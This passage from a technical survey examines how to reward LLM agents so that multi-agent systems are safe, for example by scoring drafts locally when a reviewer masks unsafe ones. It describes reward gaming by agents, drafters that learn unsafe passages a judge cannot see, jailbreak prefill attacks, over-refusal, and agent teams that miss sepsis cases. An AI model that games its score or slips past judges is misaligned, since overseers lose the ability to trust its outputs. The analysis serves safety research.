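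More recent work disagrees about whether outcome reward alone improves the steps. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it does. They study GRPO, a training method whose baseline is the average score of a group of answers to one prompt, and which divides each difference from it by the group's standard deviation σ. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning gives a correct answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and *p* the share of solutions with correct reasoning. In large groups, the average adjustment is

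(1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning, and −*p*(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning

If α is larger than β, correct reasoning becomes more likely. In the running example, α is 1 and β is *q*, so the difference that drives learning is again 1 − *q*. A perfect reviewer makes this difference zero, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Even if the reviewer catches 99% of unsafe drafts and the drafter is unsafe 30% of the time, about 98% of groups of eight drafts would have no failures after review and so provide no learning signal.

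Wen and colleagues also compared a trained 32-billion-parameter model with the model it started from. When each model got many attempts and only its best answer counted, the original model caught up. But the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024 when a language-model judge also had to accept the reasoning for an attempt to count.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, got less encouraging results from a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle tasks. They cut the model's reasoning short at each point and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. If it barely changed, the answer depended little on the reasoning. They also gave the reasoning to another model, with and without the question, to see whether it pointed to the same answer both times. Outcome training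 raised accuracy, but the first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points. On the tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Adding rewards for the two properties improved both and maintained accuracy. Neither measure checks whether the steps are correct, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other, but scoring the answer is unlikely to improve reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on.

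Correct answers often come from flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of correct solutions from various models at the start of training, and *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found it in 26% of those from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model chose the right option in a physics question after describing two magnets that repel each other as attracting. Checking the answer rewards this response, while reviewing the reasoning gives it a negative score. In *FAPO*, penalizing flawed solutions improved the final results but slowed early gains, because a model that can't yet reason well also learns from lucky answers.

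### Unsafe reasoning behind a safe answer

Zhou and colleagues' experiments are closer to masking because they concern safety. The researchers compared RECAP, which rewards only the final answer's safety, with their own method, SARA, which also rewards the reasoning. Both methods used the same 2,000 training prompts. The attack in the table forces the model to begin its reasoning with text that goes along with a harmful request. "Mismatch" means that the reasoning was unsafe and the answer safe, or the reverse.

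| Model and training | Safe answers under attack | Reasoning that recognizes the harm under attack | Mismatch under attack | Mismatch without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 87.9% | 53.4% | 33.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, answer reward | 99.4% | 57.8% | 29.1% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, both rewards | 97.4% | 75.1% | 14.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2-14B, original | 53.7% | 32.9% | 25.6% | 20.2% |
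| Qwen2-14B, answer reward | 99.0% | 70.9% | 19.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2-14B, both rewards | 95.9% | 77.0% | 15.3% | 5.4% |

Without an attack, rewarding the answer removed most of the mismatch, and the reasoning reward had no clear added benefit. Under attack, the smaller model trained with the answer reward gave safe answers 99.4% of the time, but more than a quarter of those answers followed unsafe reasoning. In the larger model, the answer reward also greatly improved the reasoning. Scoring the reasoning is therefore most justified under attack, though even then its value depends on the model.

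Zhou and colleagues also trained the smaller model on the classifier's score for the reasoning alone, with no reward for the answer. Under attack, its answers were still safe 99.4% of the time, and the mismatch fell to 15.6%. So a purely local reward can be enough to produce safe results, at least when the same model writes both parts. Rewarding only early recognition of the harm worked less well, giving safe answers in 87.4% of ordinary cases, compared with 97.4% for the classifier's score. A model can earn the early-recognition reward with one good sentence near the start, regardless of what it writes next.

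### Finding the first error

Local scores can also separate the good steps from the bad ones in a long run that failed. The raters in Uesato and colleagues' study marked the first major mistake in a solution, and the researchers then labelled every later step incorrect. In a team, this rule is unfair to an agent that tries to correct an earlier mistake. If the drafter writes an unsafe passage and the reviewer deletes half of it, the deletion is labelled incorrect because it comes after the mistake.

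Yang and colleagues propose a different method for runs in which the system scores 0. A judge reads the run up to some message and decides whether the work is still on track. It repeats this check, halving the range of messages each time, until it finds the first message that put the run off track. A run of 16 messages takes about four checks. A second judge reads the later messages and labels each one 1 if it helps bring the run back towards success and 0 if it continues the failure. The reviewer that deleted half of the passage can then get a 1, even though the result was still harmful. For the faulty message, the developer supplies a better alternative, such as a corrected version or a message from a successful run, and trains the agent to prefer it in the same situation.

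The search can miss an error that a later message repairs, which is a weakness in exactly the runs that the proposal is meant for. Suppose that the second of eight messages contains an error, the fourth repairs it, and the seventh contains a new error that ruins the result. The search checks the run up to message 4 and finds it on track, so it looks only at later messages and finds the error in the seventh but not the one in the second. Checking every message in order would find both, but could take up to eight checks instead of three.

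This procedure doesn't examine masked drafts, because the system's score is 1 and the run counts as a success. A developer could run the first judge on successful runs too, but that judge assesses whether the system can still recover after a message. If a good reviewer comes next, the system can recover from an unsafe draft. To catch the draft, the judge would have to assess whether the message itself is acceptable.

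### Judges that get it wrong

Some agents have to write unsafe text to do their job. If the reviewer tells a human supervisor that it removed an instruction to mix two named chemicals, its explanation repeats the dangerous instruction. A judge that sees only this explanation may give a 0 to the most useful agent in the system. Zhou and colleagues added the second judge because standard safety classifiers have a related limit. They can detect that a text is harmful, but not whether the writer recognizes the harm and rejects it. Telling the judge each agent's role and who will read the response would help the reviewer, but it would also give other agents a reason to present harmful text as a quotation.

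Training can tolerate some random errors by the judge. Suppose 2% of drafts are unsafe, and the judge is wrong about 5% of safe drafts and 5% of unsafe ones. About 72% of its penalties then fall on safe drafts. But a safe draft still scores 0.95 on average and an unsafe one 0.05, so training still strongly favors safe drafts. Consistent errors are worse because they don't average out. If the judge marks down every draft that mentions chemicals, the drafter learns to avoid chemistry.

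Comparing judges can miss such errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), judges from two companies rated the reasoning in 239 correct solutions and agreed on 228. This suggests that random errors were rare, but two judges can make the same mistake. A judge may also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that a reward for sound reasoning cut unsupported jumps to the answer from 175 cases to 50, while errors that did not affect the result rose from 67 to 118. The paper attributes the rise to more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small errors.

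A safety judge also rewards refusal, because a refusal contains nothing dangerous. Training with safety examples alone can also encourage refusal. One such method, STAR-1, lowered the smaller Qwen model's helpfulness score from 67.6 to 49.9 on harmless requests that sound risky. Zhou and colleagues made half of their training prompts harmless and scored the model lower on those prompts the more it refused. The smaller model's helpfulness score on the same test rose to 91.2. The larger model, which rarely refused to begin with, fell from 97.8 to 96.8.

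### Agents that protect their own score

Suppose the reviewer also gets a local safety score for what it writes. If it rewrites the draft, it leaves something dangerous in the text 5% of the time, so it averages 0.95. If it replies "no changes needed", it writes nothing dangerous and always scores 1, but the system then sends the unsafe draft to the user. A reviewer that learns to maximize its own score therefore makes the system worse as its score rises.

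Yang and colleagues worry about a related problem, in which one agent takes over the work and keeps the others from contributing to increase its own credit. They expect the Shapley value to remove this incentive because it depends on what the whole group achieves, which a local score doesn't take into account. A developer can repair the reviewer's score by also showing the judge the draft and asking whether the reviewer did its job. This works when the judge can see the damage next to the response. If the damage appears ten messages later, the judge would have to predict the rest of the run, and the score would no longer be local.

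### Acceptable parts and a harmful whole

In some failures, no single response looks wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues studied these failures in teams of Claude models that Anthropic had already trained to behave safely individually. In their main task, the agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in the scenario if the program misses it. Treating a patient costs $4,000, and discharging one costs $500. The agents know that the safety goal is to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and that the business goal is to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis. The budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, so a program that stays within budget misses at least half of the cases, and the agents have to choose between the two goals.

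The researchers gave the task to a single agent and to a team with one project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the program into eight modules and assigned one to each coder. The coders could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

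More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. In a third task, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and a language model scored the ethics. Teams built on Opus 4.1 did clearly worse than a single agent, Opus 4.7 had some gaps, and the other models had smaller ones.

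Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders who each leave it to somebody else to help. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed the missed patients less often. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem. Some said it was another agent's job, some argued it didn't need fixing, and some said nothing. Staying within an assignment is often sensible, since an agent that edits others' work uninvited can also do harm, but here no agent's assignment included the safety of the whole program.

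The researchers then changed the team in several ways. In one version, the manager named one coder as *safety lead*, responsible for the finished program and allowed to edit any file. In another, the manager wrote safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the safety score over the ordinary team, averaged over the five models. The middle column shows the share of the sepsis gain that disappears once the analysis accounts for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

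| Arrangement | Sepsis: gain in points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing | Recommender: gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable arrangement. The two seem to work differently. The lead got the team to test and repair the program, while the document had little effect on testing or repair and probably made the coders more cautious within their own modules. On the recommender, the lead alone achieved almost nothing, and testing and repair explained little of any gain. In the consulting task with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's score above the single agent's, and adding the document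 raised it further.

The effects of the arrangements are solid, because the researchers assigned them at random and ran each about 30 times per model on the two programming tasks. The explanation is less certain, because they did not assign the testing and fixing at random. All the models also come from one company. The safety score doesn't penalize unnecessary treatment, so a program that treats every patient gets a perfect score at $4,000 each. The comparison with a single agent therefore shows that the team chose a different balance between safety and cost. That is more worrying when it means missed sepsis than it would be if it meant a modest difference in cost.

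The study didn't train or reward any agent, so it can't show what local rewards would have taught the coders. But some of the teams used a similar check, in which a coder could finish a module only after a reviewer approved it. This did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A judge that reads one competent module has little to object to, while a test of the finished program exposes the missed patients immediately. That test doesn't show which of the nine agents should have acted. Naming a safety lead in advance makes one agent responsible for acting, and a local judge could then check whether that agent ran the test and what it did about the result.

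## Rewards that score both the response and the outcome

A developer can train agents on both a local score, which can reveal an unsafe draft, and a global score, which can reveal a harmful result that no single agent seems to have caused. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Holmström worked out when a second measure is worth using. He considered an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries and therefore pays by results, which also depend on luck. Adding another measure, such as a supervisor's impression, improves the contract if and only if it carries information about the worker's effort that the result doesn't. This is the *informativeness principle*, and even a very noisy measure can satisfy it.

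If the reviewer is perfect, the global score contains no information about whether the draft was safe. Any judge that flags unsafe drafts more often than safe ones adds some information. Grading the final answer again adds none if the first grade was right.

The comparison with employment has a limit. Holmström's employer cares only about the result and wants effort because it improves that result. But in the running example, unsafe drafts raise the developer's chosen average score when their task gain *g* exceeds 1 − *q*, where *q* is the reviewer's catch rate. In that case, a local judge helps only a developer who wants something the score doesn't measure.

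### How large the penalty has to be

Take *g* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.95, so that an unsafe draft scores 1.05 on average and a safe one scores 1. A judge now reads each draft before the reviewer does, and flags 90% of the unsafe drafts and 10% of the safe ones. Each flag costs the drafter λ points. The averages become

1.05 − 0.9λ for an unsafe draft, and 1 − 0.1λ for a safe one

Safe drafts score higher if 0.8λ > 0.05, which means a penalty above 0.0625. In general, the penalty has to satisfy

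λ > (*q* + *g* − 1) / (*d* − *f*)

where *d* is the share of unsafe drafts that the judge flags and *f* is the share of safe drafts that it flags by mistake. The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty for this judge and for a much worse one, again with *g* = 0.1.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Judge flags 90% of unsafe and 10% of safe drafts | Judge flags 60% of unsafe and 40% of safe drafts |
|---|---|---|
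| 91% | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.1125 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Even with a perfect reviewer, the required penalty is only *g*/(*d* − *f*). A developer who doesn't know the reviewer's catch rate, or expects it to change during training, can therefore set the penalty above the figure in the last row. If the judge flags safe and unsafe drafts equally often, no penalty is large enough, which is consistent with the informativeness principle.

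A very large penalty can also reward vague writing, because the judge sometimes flags safe drafts. Suppose the drafter can avoid every flag by writing vaguely, which loses it *b* points on the task. With the better judge, a normal safe draft loses 0.1λ on average, so vague writing scores higher if *b* is below 0.1λ. At λ = 0.07, the drafter would give up less than 0.007 points of quality to avoid flags, but at λ = 1 it would give up as much as 0.1, the whole value of *g*.

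The judge's average accuracy can also mislead the developer. Suppose the judge flags every unsafe draft except the one in ten that contains a certain subtle kind of passage. It flags 90% of unsafe drafts at the start of training. But a drafter that learns to write only the subtle kind receives no penalty, and it scores 1.05 on average if the reviewer catches 95% of these passages too. Raising λ makes this worse, because only the safe drafts then lose points.

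### Why the penalty changes the objective

Extra rewards can have unintended effects even when a developer adds them only to speed up learning. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), discuss a simulated cyclist that received a reward for moving towards its goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it gained points when it approached the goal and lost none when it rode away. Their solution was to give every state a number Φ, called its potential, and to add to the reward at each step

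*F* = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the factor by which the training discounts later rewards. If γ is 1, the additions over a whole episode cancel except for Φ(end) − Φ(start). The end has a potential of zero, and the agent doesn't choose the start, so every course of action receives the same total. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this *potential-based shaping* never changes which behaviour is best. They also proved that any extra reward without this form can change it in some environment.

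Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several learning agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011). Each agent can have its own potential without changing the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of behaviours in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

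To turn the drafter's penalty into shaping, the developer would set the potential to −λ after a flagged draft and to zero everywhere else. The drafter would lose λ when the judge flags the draft and get it back at the end of the episode, so an unsafe draft would again score 1.05 on average. Shaping can help a drafter learn faster if safe drafts already score higher, but it can't change which drafts score higher.

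The local penalty works because the drafter never gets the lost points back. By adding it, the developer lowers the expected reward for an unsafe draft by λ points times the chance of a flag, even if the user never sees the passage.

The difference also matters when the reviewer is learning, because training on a shared reward can then end with either a safe or an unsafe drafter. Shaping might make the safe result more likely, but both would remain equilibria. With the 90% judge, a lasting penalty above 0.125 removes the unsafe equilibrium, because unsafe drafts then score lower than safe ones even with a perfect reviewer.

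### The combined reward in AdvEvo-MARL

AdvEvo-MARL uses a lasting local score of this kind. Pan and colleagues give each defender the reward

*R* = α*s* + β*t* + γ*f*

where *s* is for safety, *t* for the task and *f* for formatting. (Here γ is a weight, not a discount factor.) Safety and task performance each score +1 or −1. Correct formatting scores 0.5 and incorrect formatting −0.1. In the first half of training, α is 1 and β is 0.5. The two weights then change places, so the second half emphasizes the task.

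The change makes some unsafe behaviour worthwhile. Being unsafe instead of safe lowers the defender's reward by 2α, and being correct instead of wrong raises it by 2β. An unsafe response therefore increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than α/β. In the first half this ratio is 2, so no improvement is enough. In the second half it is 0.5, so an unsafe response that raises the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 80% has a higher expected reward than a safe one.

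Pan and colleagues write that they evaluate defenders on both their own responses and the system output, but their equation has only one *s* and does not show how they combine the two scores. The simplest possibility is that they add them. However, the paper's baseline is the average reward of all the defenders in the same episode, and the global score is the same for every defender, so subtracting the baseline would remove the global score. The table shows the safety part of the reward for three defenders, with both weights set to 1.

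| Episode | Local plus global score | After subtracting the group average |
|---|---|---|
| One defender unsafe, output safe | 0, 2, 2 | −1.33, +0.67, +0.67 |
| One defender unsafe, output harmful | −2, 0, 0 | −1.33, +0.67, +0.67 |
| All defenders unsafe, output harmful | −2, −2, −2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| All defenders safe, output safe | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first two episodes produce identical updates, although only one ended in harm. If every defender is unsafe, none of them learns from the episode.

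This doesn't stop the training from favouring safety. If the defenders respond independently, an unsafe response still ends up 1.33 points below a safe one on average, compared with 2 points under the local score alone. The larger problem appears when the defenders copy each other. Suppose the first defender in a chain writes something unsafe, and each of the other two copies it with probability *c* and otherwise responds safely. The first defender's average adjustment is then

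−(4/3) × (1 − *c*)

The adjustment is −1.33 if the others never copy the unsafe message, but only −0.13 if they copy it 90% of the time. The more reliably an unsafe message spreads, the less this rule discourages the agent that started it, because the message affects the teammates' scores and therefore the baseline.

Another way to combine the scores would be to give a defender +1 if both its response and the system output are safe, and −1 otherwise. After a harmful result, every defender would get −1, so every adjustment would be zero. An unsafe defender would receive a negative adjustment only when the rest of the system had prevented the harm.

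The published equations may not fully describe the training program. Apart from formatting, an attacker's reward depends only on the final output, so it is the same for all attackers in an episode. Subtracting the attackers' average reward would leave them nothing to learn except formatting. Yet Pan and colleagues report that the attackers' prompts became more varied during training, and that defenders trained against them became safer than defenders trained on a fixed set of attacks. The program may have averaged rewards over many episodes, in which case the global score would not cancel.

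Subtracting the group average removes the global score, and an extra normalization step would not bring it back. AdvEvo-MARL uses a training algorithm called REINFORCE++. Zhang and colleagues, who use the same algorithm in *The Alignment Waltz*, subtract the average of the whole batch and divide by its standard deviation. Doing this after subtracting the group average would only shift and rescale the adjustments.

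### What its experiments compare

Pan and colleagues' ablations removed or replaced other parts of the design. Replacing the evolving attackers with a fixed pool of prompts made the defenders less safe, by 12% under the NetSafe attack and by a small amount under the other attacks. Removing the group baseline made training less stable, and the defenders' responses became about 13.3% shorter over the last 50 steps. Pan and colleagues interpret the shorter responses as excessive caution.

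They also compared joint training with training each defender alone, and joint training was again 12% safer under NetSafe. This comes closest to a test of local reward, because when an agent works alone, its response is also the system output. But an agent trained alone never handles teammates' messages, so the two setups differ in more than the reward.

The earlier method *Evo-MARL* based rewards only on the final response. Defenders received +1 if it was safe and another 0.5 if it was correct, with negative rewards for unsafe or incorrect responses. The defenders shared one set of weights. The table shows attack success rates on three safety tests and accuracy on 100 mathematics problems.

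| System | JailBreakV | HarmBench | MultiJail | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B models, untrained | 22.56% | 69% | 17% | 43% |
| 1.5B models, trained | 17.35% | 48% | 13% | 48% |
| 3B models, untrained | 51.74% | 76% | 43% | 57% |
| 3B models, trained | 46.46% | 68% | 36% | 60% |

A global reward alone can therefore make a system safer. But JailBreakV and HarmBench mainly measure how well the later agents review, because every counted prompt has already tricked the first agent. With the 1.5B models, training raised the share of unsafe responses that the later agents stopped on HarmBench from 31% to 52%. This fits the theory, since a global reward encourages better reviewing, but it doesn't show whether the same training would make a drafter safer.

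The shared weights may also help. The last agent's response goes straight to the user, so the global reward gives it direct feedback about safety. Training on that feedback also updates the weights that the earlier agents use. AdvEvo-MARL trains separate models, which don't have this advantage. It also uses a different training algorithm, different attackers and different tests, so the effect of the local score can't be isolated by comparing the two papers' results.

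### Paying a reviewer for improvement

WaltzRL, the method from *The Alignment Waltz*, gives the two roles different rewards. The conversation agent gets 1 for a response that is safe and doesn't refuse a harmless request, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent has to state whether the response is unsafe or an unnecessary refusal, and it writes comments if it finds either fault. Its reward is

*R* = 0.65 × improvement × label + 0.25 × label + 0.1 × format

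The improvement is the score of the revised response minus the score of the first one. The label term is 1 if the feedback agent's verdict matches a judge's and 0 otherwise, and the format term is 1 if a program can read the feedback agent's output. Zhang and colleagues first trained the feedback agent with the conversation agent frozen, then trained both agents and dropped the label term. The table gives the reward in each stage, assuming correct formatting.

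| First response | Feedback agent's action | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Identifies the fault, and the revision is good | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Bad | Identifies the fault, but the revision is still bad | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Bad | Gives the wrong verdict | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good | Approves it | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Good | Raises a false alarm, and the revision is bad | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The improvement term should penalize comments that make a response worse, but the formula never applies this penalty. A response can get worse only if it was already good, which means the feedback agent's verdict was wrong. The label is then 0, and multiplying by it turns the −1 into 0. In the second stage, a false alarm that ruins a good answer gets the same reward as leaving the answer alone. The missing penalty seems to have done little damage. Between the end of the first stage and the end of training,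 the accuracy of the verdicts fell from 71.4% to 70.1% on WildJailbreak and rose from 58.3% to 60.6% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

Late in joint training, most first responses are already good, so the feedback agent sees few faults to learn from. The reviewer in the running example has the same problem. The two stages address it by freezing the conversation agent at first, which gives the feedback agent a steady supply of bad responses.

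The improvement reward has the same form as potential-based shaping. Over several rounds, the improvements add up to the last score minus the first, and the feedback agent can't affect the first response. The feedback that leads to the highest final score therefore also leads to the greatest improvement, so rewarding either one should favour the same behaviour.

When Zhang and colleagues based the reward on the revised response's score instead of its improvement over the first response, harmful answers across three sets of attacks rose from 3.7% to 8.4%, while refusals of harmless requests fell from 7.6% to 6.7%. On WildJailbreak, this version gave unsafe responses 11.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the full method. The reason isn't obvious, because the two rewards are equal whenever the first response is bad and scores 0. They can differ only when the first response is good, and then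 rewarding the outcome can credit the feedback agent for quality that was already there.

Other versions of the training show what each part contributed. The figures are averages over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests.

| System | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One model, untrained | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| One model, trained | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Two agents, untrained | 13.4% | 12.7% |
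| Only the feedback agent trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Conversation agent trained on final responses only | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| Conversation agent trained on first responses only | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Conversation agent trained on both | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Training the feedback agent alone reduced harmful answers to 5.1%. If the frozen conversation agent's first responses were about as harmful as the untrained model's, masking occurred in at least 21% of the attacks. Training both agents reduced harmful answers by only another 1.4 percentage points, so it is hard to tell from the final answers whether the conversation agent has become safer. However, Zhang and colleagues also tracked the scores of its first responses during joint training and found that they improved.

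Training the conversation agent on first responses alone worked as well against attacks as training it on both first and final responses, and better than training it on final responses alone. This supports scoring the first response, although the differences are small. The comparison doesn't test a shared reward, because no version rewards a first response for the quality of its revision. The same model also writes both responses, so what it learns from one can carry over to the other.

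### A small reward for safe steps

The clearest comparison with and without a local safety score comes from a single-agent system. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a model that can search a copy of Wikipedia up to three times before it answers. The user never sees the search queries. Among the agents tested, those that issued unsafe queries also tended to give more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.75.

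On potentially harmful requests, the final answer scores −1.5 if it is unsafe and between 1 and 4 if it is safe, depending on how helpful it is. A judge also scores each query, +1 if it is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe, with slightly less weight on later queries. The training multiplies these query scores by 0.01. One unsafe query therefore subtracts 0.035 points, while an unsafe answer scores at least 2.5 points less than a safe one. On a separate set of ordinary questions, the training rewards correct answers.

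Zhan and colleagues removed the query score alone, the helpfulness score alone, and both together. Without the helpfulness score, every safe answer gets 4. The results are for a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful requests. The last two columns are for StrongREJECT, where helpfulness is the average for safe answers on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Training reward | Harmful answers: RRB | Harmful answers: StrongREJECT | Harmful answers: WildTeaming | Helpfulness | Requests that led to a search |
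|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to ordinary questions only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 2.24 | 68.6% |
| Plus answer safety | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.61 | 1.4% |
| Plus answer safety and query safety | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.70 | 19.9% |
| Plus answer safety and helpfulness | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.36 | 27.9% |
| All of these | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.65 | 4.9% |

When the reward included helpfulness, adding the query score reduced harmful answers on all three tests. The agent also searched less, and its safe answers on StrongREJECT became more helpful. When the reward didn't include helpfulness, adding the query score increased harmful answers on two of the three tests. Without the query score, an agent rewarded only for safety almost stopped searching and tended to refuse. The query score gave it a small reward for every safe query, so it searched more, which led to fuller answers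 but also more opportunities for harm.

A local safety score can therefore make the final result less safe, because it can reward an activity that carries some risk. This is a milder form of the simulated cyclist problem. A local penalty with no reward for safe queries would avoid rewarding the agent for searching, but might teach it never to search.

The improvement from using all the scores is surprisingly large for such a small addition. Zhan and colleagues found similar benefits with other positive weights for the query score, although ordinary question answering became less stable as the weight grew. Each figure averages three runs. The untrained models were also run three times, so these may be repeated tests of one trained model. If so, they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

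Removing unsafe steps afterwards was much less effective. When the researchers blocked unsafe queries from the agent trained only on correct answers, harmful answers fell from 36.3% to 31.1% on StrongREJECT and from 87.3% to 84.7% on WildTeaming. The combined reward didn't noticeably harm ordinary performance, as accuracy on TriviaQA was 54.9% with or without the safety scores.

### Mixing team and individual scores

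Hangyu Mao and colleagues compared global, local and mixed rewards in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020). Their agents choose how to route data through a network. A global reward could make some agents lazy, while a local one could make them selfish. Both tended to produce worse routing than mixtures of the two, and mixtures that adapted during training did best. These experiments don't test masking, because poor routing is visible in the network's performance.

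Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, cite this work for the reward in their method AT-GRPO:

agent's reward = α × team score + local score

In one system, a coder writes a program, a tester writes tests for it, and the two revise their work over up to four turns. The team score is the share of a trusted set of tests that the program passes. The coder's local score is the pass rate of its own code, so it largely measures the same thing as the team score. The tester's local score is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. A tester rewarded only on this score could do well by writing trivial tests that any program passes. Adding the team score gives it a reason to write tests that help the coder find mistakes.

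The team score can have this effect on the tester only if it reflects what the coder does after reading each set of tests. At each turn, an agent writes four alternatives from the same starting point, and the training compares their rewards. If the program gets its team score before the coder has seen the new tests, all four sets of tests share that score, and it cancels out of the comparison, as it would in AdvEvo-MARL.

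On long planning tasks, AT-GRPO reached 96.0% to 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14.0% to 47.0% for a single agent trained by reinforcement learning. This comparison tests the whole method, including the division of labour, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the mixed reward. Zhao and colleagues set α to 1 and did not tune it.

Evidence about the weights comes from a method that changes the agents' instructions and leaves the models alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASPO*, have one model propose new instructions for an agent and another compare the results with those of the old instructions on ten sample questions. The score for each question is

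0.4 × local + 0.4 × next agents + 0.2 × global

The local term is 1 if the agent's own output is better than before. The middle term is the share of the agents immediately after it whose outputs are better, and the global term is 1 if the system's output is better. Wang and colleagues also collect cases in which an agent's own output improves but the outputs of the next agents or the system do not, and show them to the model that proposes instructions.

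In a chain of agents built on Qwen3-8B, average accuracy over six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks was 65.31% with the original instructions, 67.77% when the score used only the local term, and 70.39% when it used all three terms (local, next-agent and global). Accuracy was higher with the full score than with the local term alone on every benchmark. Wang and colleagues also varied the weights and got the best results when the local and next-agent terms had high weights and the global term a lower one.

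These weights suit accuracy, but they could fail when the final answer masks an unsafe draft, even if the judge recognizes that the draft is unsafe. Suppose new instructions make the drafter write fuller but unsafe drafts, which the reviewer turns into better final answers. The instructions earn 0 on the local term, but the reviewer is both the next agent and the last one, so its improved answer earns them 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Instructions that improve only the draft's safety earn 0.4. They would score higher than the unsafe instructions only if the local term had more than half of the total weight.

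## Does an unsafe output matter if the system catches it?

Giving that much weight to the draft's safety makes sense only if an unsafe draft is worth preventing even when the reviewer removes the dangerous passage. The case for preventing it rests on three premises:

1. A caught output still carries a risk that the global reward omits.
2. Training on the global reward alone leaves the unsafe habit in place.
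3. Scoring the agent's own output reduces the habit at an acceptable cost.

The argument holds only if all of them are true. A developer who accepts the first two, but finds that penalizing drafters makes them refuse too many harmless requests, could reasonably add a second reviewer instead.

### Risks that the global reward omits

During training, the global reward already penalizes unsafe drafts that the reviewer misses, so an imperfect reviewer isn't enough to establish the first premise. The premise requires harm that the training scores don't reflect, either because it happens later or because the grader never sees it.

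An unsafe drafter can cause harm later if the reviewer breaks down, or if the developer removes the reviewer to save money or uses the same drafter in another product. The table shows the share of outputs that are harmful for a drafter that is unsafe 30% of the time and for one that is unsafe 1% of the time. In the middle column, drafts go straight to the user whenever the reviewer is missing.

| Drafter | Reviewer catches 95% | Same reviewer, missing 1% of the time | No reviewer |
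|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 30% of the time | 1.5% | 1.8% | 30% |
| Unsafe 1% of the time | 0.05% | 0.06% | 1% |

With the reviewer in place, both systems look fairly safe. A developer who checks 50 final answers from the worse system has a 47% chance of finding nothing wrong, but one who reads 50 of its drafts would find about 15 unsafe ones. Software that holds every draft until the reviewer approves it would prevent the increase in the middle column, but it can't help a developer who has removed the reviewer.

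The table assumes that the reviewer catches 95% of unsafe drafts from any drafter. This can fail if the two models share blind spots. Suppose the reviewer always misses one subtle kind of unsafe passage, which appears in 5% of unsafe drafts, and catches every other unsafe draft. The worse drafter still leads to 1.5% harmful outputs. Now suppose the drafter is trained with a local judge that has the same blind spot, until the judge detects no unsafe drafts. Unsafe drafts fall from 30% to 1.5%, but harmful outputs stay at 1.5% because only the subtle passages remain. The training makes the drafter much safer to use alone but doesn't make the system with this reviewer any safer. If the grader of the final answers also misses these passages, the global reward omits a real risk, but adding a local score from this judge can't remove it.

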